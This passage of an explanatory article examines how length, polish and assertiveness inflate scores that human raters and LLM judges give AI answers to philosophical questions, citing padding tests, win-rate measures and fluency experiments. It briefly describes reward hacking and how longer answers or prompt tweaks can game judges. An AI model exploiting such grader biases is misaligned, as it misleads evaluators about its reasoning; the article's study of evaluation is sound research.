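# Length, fluency and confidence biases in judging philosophical text from AI systems

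## How philosophical answers from AI systems are scored

Length, fluency and confidence biases are tendencies to score an answer higher because it is longer, more polished or more assertive, even though its argument is no better. They affect both human graders and the large language models (LLMs) that now do much of the scoring in their place. In subjects where people can check the answer, they tend to discover when a score was based on presentation. Philosophical answers can seldom be checked this way, so a well-presented answer from an AI system may keep a higher score than its reasoning justifies.

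### Questions with an answer key and questions without one

In a correctness-graded task, an answer key, a test or a formal proof checker settles the score. One example is the school chemistry question of how many moles of sodium hydroxide fully neutralise one mole of sulfuric acid. The answer is two, so a grader with the key gives the same mark to the single word "two" as to a page of correct working that arrives at two, and no marks to a well-written page that arrives at three. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, contrast closed-ended tasks such as multiple-choice questions, whose scores are easy to produce and trust, with open-ended tasks, where it is hard to collect enough reference answers to cover every valid reply. The same subject can include both kinds of task. Chemists write research proposals, which have no answer key, and philosophy students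 can be given a multiple-choice quiz on what Kant wrote, which has one.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a conceptual question as one that has no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. One example is whether an "ought" can be derived from an "is", that is, whether premises that only describe the world can ever entail a conclusion about what someone morally ought to do. David Hume raised this doubt in the eighteenth century, and philosophers still argue about it. Questions about ethics, free will and consciousness are the standard examples. An open problem in mathematics is not conceptual, however hard it is, because a proof would settle it. Many topics are mixed. Work on voting systems, for example, involves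 both the mathematical question of whether a list of axioms is consistent and the conceptual question of whether those axioms capture what anyone means by a fair election.

A grader can score a philosophical answer on whether its arguments make progress. Someone who doesn't know whether utilitarianism (roughly, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare) is true can still judge whether an objection to it succeeds. Cooper and colleagues maintain that arguments are less contentious to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the grader knows what the other side has already said. For example, an objection based on infinite amounts of welfare has force against utilitarianism in general, but almost none if the defender has restricted the theory to finite cases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly says that people in conceptual domains often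 dispute the conclusion but can still judge individual arguments. Evaluating arguments still takes judgment. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, observes that when exams are marked without the official answer, "grading turns back into answering", and philosophy graders almost never have an official answer.

### Raters, judges and reward models

A human rater is anyone who scores or compares answers, whether a crowd worker, a student or a professional philosopher. Careful rating is slow. The experts who rated arguments for Cooper and colleagues needed about five to fifteen minutes for one short position and one critique of it. Researchers who want thousands of scores therefore often use an LLM judge, which is a large language model that scores or compares answers. They give it the question, the answer and usually some instructions, and it returns a number or a choice.

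Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define a reward model as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for the quality of the response. Developers usually make one by further training a language model on preference judgments. They then use its scores to train other models or to pick the best of several drafts. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that when a reward model rewards features unrelated to the task, the model being trained can learn to produce those features instead of better answers, a failure called reward hacking. Reward models for philosophy are at an early stage. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* presents a judge fine-tuned on expert ratings as a step toward them, and warns that reward hacking will probably be a major challenge.

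A rater or judge may score each answer on a scale, such as 0 to 1 or 1 to 10, or pick the better of two answers to the same question. The share of these pairwise comparisons that a system wins is its win rate. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 everyday instructions, uses pairwise comparisons. An LLM judge compares the answer of the system under study with that of a fixed baseline system and returns the probability that the studied system's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, times 100, so a system compared with itself gets 50%. Because a win rate only measures how a system does against a particular rival, a system could have a win rate of 80% on philosophical questions even if every answer from both systems was poor.

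Raters and judges often work from a rubric, written instructions on which properties to score and how. Rubrics for philosophical text tend to reward reasons more than verdicts. Cooper and colleagues' rubric includes separate scales for how central the attacked claim is to the position, how far the critique refutes it, and how much of the critique is true. MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas that *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines, comes with lists of the considerations and reasoning steps that a good moral analysis should include, each weighted by importance. An answer can earn credit for mentioning that a promise is at stake even if the grader rejects its final advice. This kind of scoring suits moral questions better than an answer key would, but it also gives longer answers more chances to touch on a criterion.

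### The score as a sum

A simple equation makes the biases precise:

score = argument quality + a × length + b × fluency + c × confidence + noise

The score should measure argument quality, meaning how good the answer's reasoning is. Length, fluency and confidence are surface features, which are properties of the wording that can change while the argument stays the same. Their weights, a, b and c respectively, give the number of points the score moves when that feature rises by one unit and everything else stays the same. Noise is chance variation, such as the same rater giving the same essay a 6 one day and a 7 the next. With argument quality held fixed, a non-zero a is a length bias, a non-zero b is a fluency bias, and a non-zero c is a confidence bias. Score inflation is the sum of the three features, each multiplied by its weight.

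Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater's length bias adds 0.5 points per hundred words on a ten-point scale. If two answers make the same argument equally well but one is 300 words longer, the longer one will score 1.5 points higher on average. Length bias can also be negative, as when a rater tired of long essays marks them down for their length.

A pairwise comparison depends only on the differences between the two answers. Let D be the difference in argument quality between answers A and B plus the weighted differences in their surface features. The usual statistical model sets the probability that A wins at 1 / (1 + e^(−D)). Equal answers give D = 0 and a probability of one half. If the arguments are equally good and A's extra length adds 1 to D, A wins about 73% of the time. The weights here are in log-odds rather than the points of a single score, so weights from comparison studies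 and rating studies are not directly comparable. Both the comparison model and the single-score model are generalised linear models, which *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends for examining automated graders. In such a model the expected score, after a suitable transformation, equals a weighted sum of properties of the answer and of the grader.

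The equation is a considerable simplification. It assumes that the tenth extra hundred words add as much to the score as the first, and it ignores the possibility that polish matters more in a long answer than in a short one. It also doesn't properly account for incompetent judges. Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment bias, where the score shifts systematically with irrelevant attributes while the answer's quality stays fixed, from judgment error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess quality. For example, a judge that misses an equivocation in a short, plainly worded answer has made an error that the wording didn't cause. A more capable judge may avoid such errors and still be biased. Bias and error probably occur together more often in philosophy than in other fields, because a judge that cannot follow an argument has little to go on except how it reads.

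### Why a correlation is not yet a bias

Suppose longer essays score higher in a set of a few hundred. Leaving polish and tone aside, the slope of score on length is a + d, where a is the direct effect of length on score and d is the average gain in argument quality per extra unit of length in that set, so the slope alone doesn't give a. The slope can be steep when a is zero, for instance because the people who thought hardest also wrote most. A real length bias can also stay hidden if the weakest writers padded their essays and made d negative. Lin gives completeness as the usual reason longer examination answers score higher. Within one question, an answer that covers more of the marking criteria is both longer and better.

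Reber and colleagues point out that reward models can seem to respond to a text's mood when they do not. If the gloomy texts in a sample also contain more typing errors, comparing them with the cheerful texts measures the effect of the errors as well. They therefore define the effect of a feature causally, as the average of R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀), where x is the question, R is the reward, and y₁ and y₀ are two versions of one answer that differ only in that feature.

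Cooper and colleagues give a philosophical example in which the longer text deserves its higher score. The argument under attack uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. The premises seem only to describe what Aunt Dahlia believes and how reliable she is, yet the conclusion is about what Bertie morally ought to do.

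One critique, less than thirty words long, is that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because reporting that somebody holds a moral belief is not making a moral claim. Another critique, of more than ninety words, is that the "ought" is in the premise that all her beliefs are true. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it, which is a moral claim. Three expert raters gave the short critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05 and the long one scores between 0.95 and 1. Length bias isn't needed to explain the gap, because the extra words in the long critique convey the distinction between reporting a moral belief and making a moral claim.

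### Legitimate and illegitimate effects of style

A feature of the wording can legitimately raise a score by making the argument better or by making it possible to tell what the argument is. In the equation, this effect belongs to argument quality. Only illegitimate effects, which raise the score without improving or clarifying the argument, belong in a, b and c.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, which covers general chat answers, Dubois and colleagues distinguish direct effects, which reflect the quality of the response, from indirect effects that operate through length, and they try to remove the indirect ones. Applied to philosophy without adjustment, that rule could remove some of the credit for a needed distinction along with the credit for padding, since both add length. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric scores with preference judgments, similarly cautions that longer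 outputs may contain more useful analysis, so a shift in preference with length does not isolate the bias.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tries to break down the effect of length by dividing the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, while information mass is the amount of information in the response. Pasting the same text three times makes a response longer but adds no information. However, the amount of information is a poor measure of philosophical quality. An answer that summarises nine schools of metaethics contains more information than the long critique of Aunt Dahlia, but may contain less argument.

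Fluency bias is harder to identify, because clarity is itself a merit of philosophical writing. The University of Utah's *Writing and Analysis in Philosophy Courses*, a grading guide for students, has separate columns for writing and analysis. Under writing, it calls for examples and explanations of jargon, both of which lengthen an essay. The rubric of Cooper and colleagues measures clarity more narrowly, by how well a reader can determine, after some effort, what the critique claims. On that scale, a dense and rigorous proof can get full marks, and smooth prose can score badly if it makes no definite claim. Readability may even conflict with rigour. *Clarity-Rigour-Progress* (2025), an article on the ideals of analytic philosophy, considers the defence that inaccessible writing is an acceptable consequence of rigour. If that defence is right even some of the time, a judge who prefers easy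 reading will sometimes mark down the better argument.

Graders need a separate rule for padding. Cooper and colleagues' rubric has a scale for "dead weight", meaning content that doesn't argue, clarify or inform, such as a complaint that a position neglects the complexities of an issue when the critic names none of them. By default, wordiness alone does not count as dead weight. A stricter grader might deduct for it and so rate the wordier of two otherwise identical answers slightly lower. The choice between these rules determines what counts as holding quality fixed while varying length.

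Under the rubric, two critiques that give the same reasons are equally strong, even if one says a claim is wrong and the other says it may not hold. Tone can still affect correctness, because "this is false" and "this may be false" are different claims, and the second can be true when the first is not. A rater may fairly penalise an answer that claims more than its reasons support, but giving extra credit for sounding sure is bias.

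### What hangs on the scores

Researchers use scores of this kind to ask whether AI systems do philosophy as well as they do science. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) hold that models are typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify empirically or mathematically, because current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. They want to measure this shortfall because much of the work of making advanced AI less risky involves such tasks. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith likewise accepts that AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, may take a lot of conceptual research that experiments and formal methods cannot easily evaluate. Length, fluency and confidence may all affect a philosophy score, whereas an answer key keeps them out of a science score, so the gap between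 a system's philosophy and its science can look smaller than it is.

Some proposals would rely even more on scores. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog suggests that human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they agree with the graders. The systems selected this way would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can write, which is plausible for readers who attend to the argument. But if the first graders respond partly to length, polish and tone, the systems they select may do the same in every later round.

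## Why longer answers score higher

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure, because a computer can count words. Determining how much of its effect on a score is bias is harder, since good answers often need more words. A longer answer can score higher for several reasons, and only some of them should count toward the length-bias weight a.

Longer answers score higher partly because they can cover more of the relevant considerations. An answer on whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient deserves extra points if it deals properly with the patient's wishes, her right to know, other patients' trust in doctors, and what the family has asked for.

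Longer answers also benefit from luck. An answer that makes ten points is more likely than one that makes two to include the point a particular judge was hoping for, even if the writer didn't know which of the ten were good.

Readers may also treat length as a sign of effort. A student who fills six pages in an hour has plainly worked at it, and a marker may want to reward that. A language model can fill six pages in about a minute, so length doesn't show effort, though human raters may still treat it as if it did out of habit. There is little direct evidence on this. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) suggests a different origin for the bias in LLM judges. People tended to choose the longer answer in the preference data it examined, and GPT-4 may have learned to do the same from similar data.

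Finally, padding often goes unpenalized. Under the default rule in Cooper and colleagues' rubric, wordiness alone does not lower a score, and a judge may overlook faults in a long text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that on three of six datasets, four judge models generally became less accurate as outputs grew longer. The other three datasets showed no steady decline.

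### Five objections instead of one

Suppose a question asks for criticism of an argument, and each objection a system offers has an independent 20% chance of succeeding. A system that offers five objections has a 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, chance that at least one succeeds, compared with 20% for a system that offers only one. The system that offers five is no better at philosophy, because on average one in five of its objections succeeds, the same rate as for the other system.

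The scoring rule determines whether the longer answer scores higher. If a good objection is worth one point, the expected scores are as follows.

| Scoring rule | One objection | Five objections |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best objection counts | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| One point for every good objection | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Share of the objections that are good | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One point for every good objection, minus one for every bad one | −0.60 | −3.00 |

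A checklist of considerations, such as the one that comes with MoReBench, gives a point for every good item. An overall impression may work more like the best-objection rule, if the reader remembers the most convincing objection and forgets the rest. Writing more raises the expected score under both rules, but not under the share rule, which scores the proportion of objections that succeed. Deducting a full point for every failed objection overcorrects, since a system would then do best by offering none. A smaller deduction is more sensible. For example, if only the best objection counts, each objection has a 0.2 chance of succeeding, and each incurs a 0.1-point deduction, then a fourth objection is barely worth including, because it raises the chance of at least one success by 0.2 × 0.8³, or about 0.102. A fifth adds only about 0.08, which is less than the deduction.

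Even the share rule can favour the longer answer once a researcher turns the scores into pairwise comparisons. The single objection fails 80% of the time, and the longer answer then wins if any of its five objections succeeds. The longer answer therefore has the higher share in about 54% of comparisons and the shorter one in about 20%, while the rest are ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives the longer answer a win rate of 67%, although the two answers have the same average score.

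These figures depend on the objections being independent. If five objections to utilitarianism all rely on infinite amounts of welfare, a single reply can defeat them all, and the five together are no more likely to succeed than one. In most real lists, the objections are probably partly independent.

A philosopher looking for ideas for a paper might reasonably prefer a list of five objections, because she can throw four away. But the best-objection rule is a misleading test of how well a system reasons. Telling good objections from bad ones is a large part of doing philosophy, and a system that lists them all leaves that work to the reader.

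### Padding and added detail

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of padding in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so an answer with five items now had ten. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 preferred it in only two. The judges correctly declared a tie when given two identical answers, so they were not choosing at random.

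The 23 answers came from a general benchmark, and a repeated list is fairly easy to spot. Repetition in philosophy can be harder to detect. An essay on lying to patients might object that lying treats the patient as a mere means, disregards her autonomy, and fails to respect her as a rational agent. A judge could count these as three objections, though they are arguably the same one.

To help separate the effect of padding from that of added content, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer everyday instructions in several styles, then had it judge each version against its ordinary answers. Pasting the same answer three times lowered the win rate below 50%, as did asking for lengthy answers full of broad, unrelated details. Asking for a thorough answer raised the win rate to about 66%, while asking for a brief one cut it to 16%. Human raters gave similar results, with win rates of 62% for the detailed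 answers and 11% for the concise ones. All ten reward models tested also scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with the ordinary answers in between.

On this evidence, length raises scores mainly when it adds content, and crude padding can lower them. The added content still may not have deserved the credit. Someone who asks for help with an everyday task often wants more detail, but a reader of a philosophical answer may want one objection pursued further.

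Extra detail is also easy to obtain. Hu and colleagues used a short prompt to instruct GPT-4 to give richly detailed, relevant and logical answers. These beat GPT-4's ordinary answers 70% of the time according to the LLM judge and 67% according to human raters. Some of the gain may reflect better reasoning, since the instructions covered logic as well as detail. Still, on a philosophy benchmark based on win rates, a system could easily appear better at philosophy when its developer had only changed the instructions.

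Hu and colleagues give an example close to a moral question, in which the task was to decide whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot was offensive. GPT-4, as judge, chose an answer of around 600 words over one of about 200, while the human voters chose the shorter one. Hu and colleagues consider the question too simple to need such a long discussion.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) provides some evidence from argumentative text as well. GPT-4-Turbo, judging debates between language models, gave higher ratings to debaters who used longer arguments, over a range from 100 to 300 words. But *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that some judges don't prefer longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter of two answers with the same content, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five judges in that study chose a complete answer over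 a truncated one at least 88% of the time, which is the right preference, because an argument that breaks off before its conclusion is worse than the whole argument.

### Measuring judges against human raters

Padding tests use artificial text. With ordinary answers, researchers need some other way to tell a length bias from a justified preference, and the usual approach is to compare the judge with people. Saito and colleagues began by having GPT-4 compare answers to three creative prompts, one of which asked for a travel blog about Hawaii. When the difference in word count was large, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer. They point out that this could be good judgment, because the longer blogs may have been better. They then turned to a set of conversations that people had already compared, and proposed a measure equivalent to this:

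length bias = accuracy when people chose the longer answer − accuracy when people chose the shorter answer

Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which the judge agrees with the human choice. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time when they choose the longer answer, but only 50% when they choose the shorter one, has a length bias of 0.30. Saito and colleagues measured 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

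Saito and colleagues borrowed their measure of length bias from research on fairness, which usually deals with attributes such as race or gender that should play no part in a decision. They argue that length is different, because a judge should sometimes take it into account. Under their measure, a judge can consider length and still count as unbiased, as long as it is equally accurate when people preferred the longer answer and when they preferred the shorter one.

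The measure takes human choices as correct, so a value of zero means only that the judge makes no more mistakes in one direction than in the other. If people favour long answers for bad reasons and the judge copies them perfectly, the measure is still zero. It also treats an answer ten words longer the same as one ten times longer, as Saito and colleagues acknowledge. Mistakes in the human choices can make even a perfect judge appear to have a length bias. If the longer answer really is better in most pairs, a larger proportion of the cases where people chose the shorter one will be mistakes, so a perfect judge will disagree with people more often in those cases.

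Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, applied the same measure to models that judge answers to questions about images. The length bias was 32.9 percentage points for GPT-4o, 26.7 for Llama-3.2-90B and 9.9 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. They measured bias toward informativeness in a similar way, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or examples. This bias was much larger, at 59.0 points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

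In one example from Zou and colleagues, the question is about the name of a park in a picture. One answer is that the picture doesn't show the name, which is correct. The other is an invented name, with the claim that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, even though the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues then lengthened the shorter answer in each pair, without adding information, until the two were within five words of each other. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, so most of it remained.

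If this carries over to philosophy, a word limit will not be enough. One answer might attribute to Kant a precise doctrine he never held, while another of the same length explains that the texts leave the matter open. The first appears to contain more information, and a judge who doesn't have the texts at hand may well prefer it.

In more recent comparisons, people also favoured longer answers, and many model judges did so slightly more. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human choices on 2,205 pairs of answers to general instructions in seven languages and compared them with those of twelve model judges from 2024 and 2025. On average, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%. Ten of the twelve judges favoured length more than people did.

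For overall quality, the judges chose the longer answer about as often as people did when the two answers differed by less than 25% in length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. The gap also varied by criterion, at 6.5 points for how natural an answer sounded but only 1.4 points for whether it did what the user had asked. Mikhailov and colleagues caution that length and content vary together in their data, so the figures don't isolate the effect of wordiness. The result for very unequal answers is probably the most relevant to philosophy, since a chatbot's essay can easily be twice as long as a person's careful reply.

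*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar human preference in spoken dialogue. Its measure was the percentage of comparisons won by the longer reply minus the percentage won by the shorter one. The result was 12.9 points for human raters, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime, 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 4.1 for Gemini-2.5-pro. These figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that LLM judges overvalue length more than people do. Gemini-2.5-pro favoured length much less than the human raters did, and the confidence intervals for the other two models overlap with the human one. The figures also don't adjust for quality, and some of the longer replies were presumably better. Spoken replies may not be a good guide to essays either, since a listener can't skim.

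LLM judges evidently do not always favor longer answers. In *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026), a study of a scientific task, the correlation between an answer's length and its score from an LLM judge was never above 0.15. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the task, but the extra length did not raise their scores. Length bias may be weaker where a judge has firm facts to compare an answer with, which would make it a greater problem in philosophy, but the study did not test that explanation.

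### Length and essay marks

Teachers and examiners were arguing about length long before anyone used a language model as a judge. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reviews this older research. Most of the studies in one earlier survey found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between length and marks. Word count accounted for 39% of the variation in essay scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. In another study, a formula that used only the number of words and its square accounted for 53% of the variation in human marks. Developers usually fit automated scoring systems to human marks, and one such system, e-rater, weighted length even more heavily than the human markers did. Two studies found a slightly stronger link between length and marks among experienced markers than among novices.

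This correlation could just mean that better writers write more. Fleckenstein and colleagues examined this with essays by 2,722 secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland. The students had thirty minutes to write in English about whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject. Their English proficiency and background factors such as gender and general cognitive ability accounted for 38% of the variation in marks from trained raters. Adding word count raised this to 62%.

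The additional 24 percentage points are not all bias. The proficiency measure combined school grades, reading, listening and the students' confidence in their own writing, but not their ability to construct an argument, which could lead to both longer essays and better marks. Fleckenstein and colleagues also suggest that length may be a fair sign of fluency when someone is writing in a foreign language under a time limit. This defence doesn't apply to AI systems, which can write at almost any length in any major language. A rater who has learned to trust length when marking exams may therefore be misled by it when marking a chatbot's philosophy essay.

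In a second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues gave 84 trainee teachers essays that varied in length but had the same marks from the trained raters. On a scale from 0 to 5, the trainees gave the short essays an average of 3.11 and the long ones 2.70. The difference was greatest among the weakest essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49. Perhaps the trainees thought that length made a bad essay worse, or noticed more mistakes in the longer ones.

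Fleckenstein and colleagues discuss another possible explanation for the result. The experiment held the trained raters' marks fixed, but those marks may themselves be biased by length. If the trained raters gave long essays extra points for their length, a long essay with a mark of 2 would be worse than a short essay with the same mark, and an unbiased reader would rate it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues think it implausible that the trainees were less biased than the trained raters. But without a measure of essay quality that doesn't depend on anyone's marks, the experiment cannot show whether the trainees were penalising length or the trained raters had been rewarding it.

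## How polished prose affects judgment

Polished prose can raise a text's score without improving its content. Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes in information. Familiar words, simple sentences and a clean typeface all increase it. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, cites earlier experiments in which people judged statements truer when they were easier to process, and liked easier material more.

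One explanation is that people replace a hard question with an easy one. A reader who finds it difficult to say whether a defence of free will succeeds may instead judge the argument by how easy it was to follow.

Even handwriting may affect how philosophical work is judged. In a comment under Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Matthew Braham describes marking 49 answers to an ethics exam question and admits he was lenient with elegant handwriting and harsh with scrawl. One marker's recollection is weak evidence, but it does concern philosophical answers.

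### Oppenheimer's experiments

In Oppenheimer's survey of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an academic essay sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer ran five experiments to test whether this works.

The first experiment used excerpts from six personal statements by applicants to graduate programmes in English. In one version, Oppenheimer replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in a word processor's thesaurus, so that "the meaning of the novel" became "the connotation of the narrative". Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence. On a scale from −7 to 7 combining decision and confidence, the original excerpts averaged 0.67, versions with every third eligible word replaced averaged −0.17, and versions with all of them replaced averaged −2.1. Oppenheimer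 reports the difference between the three groups as significant at the 5% level, but the F statistic of 2.46 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09. The correlation between complexity and rating is significant at the 5% level.

The lower ratings may also have been deserved, since a connotation isn't a meaning and not every narrative is a novel. Oppenheimer therefore looked for two texts with the same content that nobody had altered for the experiment, and chose two published translations of a paragraph from Descartes' *Meditations*. (The paper places the paragraph in the Fourth Meditation, but it is the opening of the Fifth.) In Tweyman's 82-word version, Descartes says that "my principal task is to endeavor to emerge from the state of doubt". Heffernan's version has 98 words and begins: "There remain to be investigated by me many things". Thirty-nine students each read one translation. Half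 believed that the author was Descartes and half that the author was anonymous. They rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7, with these averages:

| What students believed | Simpler translation | More complex translation |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes wrote it | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| An anonymous author wrote it | 4.7 | 4.0 |

The simpler translation made the author seem cleverer by about 0.8 points, whether or not the students thought they were reading Descartes. Descartes' name made a bigger difference, about 1.7 points.

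The experiment has several weaknesses as evidence about philosophical text. Each group had only about ten students, and the p-value for the effect of the translation is about 0.06 on a two-sided test. Oppenheimer concedes that the more complex version may simply be the less skilful translation. The students also had no reasoning to assess, because Descartes only announces in the passage what he will do next. Oppenheimer asked them about the author, not the quality of the passage. The experiment shows at most that readers form an impression of a philosopher from the prose. It doesn't show whether they would keep that impression after examining an argument closely.

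In the third experiment, Oppenheimer made a text simpler instead of harder. He chose the abstract with the highest proportion of long words from 25 sociology dissertation abstracts and replaced the long words with short synonyms. Among the 85 students who took part, those who read the simplified version rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 on average, compared with 4.26 for those who read the original. This is good evidence that mechanical word replacement did not cause the low ratings in the first experiment.

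However, the simplification also changed what the abstract meant. It replaced "institutional theory", a particular approach within sociology, with "social theory", a much broader term. The students rewarded the less precise text, perhaps because they didn't know the difference. The same could easily happen in philosophy. "The mind supervenes on the brain" means that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. An answer that says the mind "depends on" the brain makes a different claim, but a crowd worker might prefer it because it's easier to read.

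Oppenheimer expects that specialists might react differently, because they find their own jargon easy to read and may take its absence as a sign that the author is an outsider. If so, the fluency bias measured by the weight b could lead one group of raters to favour plain wording and another to favour technical wording in the same pair of answers.

The last two experiments changed only how the text looked. Readers of an essay in a hard-to-read font rated its author's intelligence at 4.04, while readers of the same essay in Times New Roman rated it at 4.50. But when the difficulty came from a printer that was obviously low on toner, readers of the faint copy gave a higher rating (5.0) than readers of the clear one (4.0). Oppenheimer argues that people who can see an irrelevant cause of the difficulty try to allow for it and overcorrect. The toner experiment had only 27 students, so the size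 of the reversal is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that warning raters about polish could make them unfair to well-written answers.

### When obscurity impresses

Some philosophers have won great reputations with prose that hardly anyone can follow. In *The Guru Effect*, Sperber argues that readers all too often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". He traces this to how people trust and interpret authorities, and argues that it can lead a whole population to increasingly overrate them. For example, each admirer of a difficult book gives the next reader another reason to assume that the book is worth the effort.

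Readers understandably infer that a hard text contains hard ideas, because they normally assume that the writer is being as clear as the subject allows. Oppenheimer mentions this as a reason to expect long words to impress readers, along with the possibility that people who have struggled through a text want to believe it was worth the effort.

Some experiments have used pseudo-profound sentences, which sound deep but have no clear meaning. An invented example is "Awareness is the silence in which becoming remembers itself." According to PsyPost's *Bullshit is deemed more credible if attributed to a scientist*, Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues found that people judged obscure statements more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. They call this the Einstein effect, because people accept that E = mc² on Einstein's authority without understanding it. The finding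 supports Sperber's emphasis on authority, but it doesn't compare obscure statements with clear ones.

Obscurity can also count against a text. Levy notes in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review* that people reserve the accusation of bullshit for philosophy they find difficult or obscure. A critic may find an essay of numbered premises and formal proofs sterile, but is unlikely to call it bullshit. Levy thinks the accusation generally comes from readers who lack intellectual charity, which is the willingness to look for a sensible interpretation. Whether an opaque paragraph seems profound or empty may therefore depend on how charitable the reader is.

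Readers rated Descartes 0.9 points lower when they read the more complex translation, a slightly larger drop than for the anonymous author. A famous name is therefore not enough to produce a guru effect, at least when readers can work out what the passage means. Obscurity probably helps most when readers trust the author, can't understand the content, and don't expect to have to explain it. Clear prose should do better when the author is unknown and the reader can follow the text with some effort.

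Most blind comparisons of AI answers are closer to the second situation, since the rater doesn't know who wrote the text and chatbots tend to write accessible prose. The exceptions will mostly be technical answers. For example, a crowd worker who reads a page of modal logic in an answer about God's existence can't check it, and may assume that the author could check it.

A text can also be easy to read yet obscure. "Free will is less something we have than something we practise" contains no difficult word, but it's hard to say what would make it false. If someone objects that addicts practise choosing and still aren't free, a defender can reply that this isn't what "practise" meant. Such vagueness is more dangerous for a grader than jargon, because the grader feels no difficulty that might prompt a second look. Raters using Cooper and colleagues' clarity scale should catch such a sentence,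 provided they try to write down what it claims.

### Predictable text and LLM judges

An LLM judge has no trouble with fonts or handwriting, but it does find some texts more predictable than others. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a particular model:

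perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that occurred. Suppose a model reads "Kant held that lying is" and gives "always" a probability of 1/2, then gives "wrong" a probability of 1/2. The perplexity of those two words is (1/4)^(−1/2) = 2, as if the model had faced two equally likely options each time. If the text instead continues "always expensive", and the model gives "expensive" a probability of 1/5,000, the perplexity is 100.

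Models write by choosing fairly probable tokens, so a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, meaning that it can predict them well. If a model acting as a judge preferred predictable text, it would tend to prefer its own answers and those of similar models, even without recognising them. This fluency bias would favour text that is familiar to the model, which may not be easy for a person to read. A standard legal disclaimer, for example, is highly predictable but tiresome to read.

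A bias towards predictable text would be especially harmful in philosophy. Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion asks the reader to imagine waking up connected to an unconscious violinist who needs the use of the reader's kidneys. Before Thomson's essay, this scenario would have been very improbable in a discussion of abortion, so a judge that favoured predictable text would have preferred another summary of the debate about when life begins.

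Predictability doesn't explain every preference of LLM judges, however. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares model and human judgments of short stories, which, like philosophy, have no answer key. In each of 60 pairs, both stories were written from the same prompt, one by a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and the other by an older or more basic model. Seven undergraduates compared the stories on five aspects of psychological depth, such as empathy and narrative complexity. A group of LLM judges, chosen for their agreement with earlier human ratings, scored the same stories.

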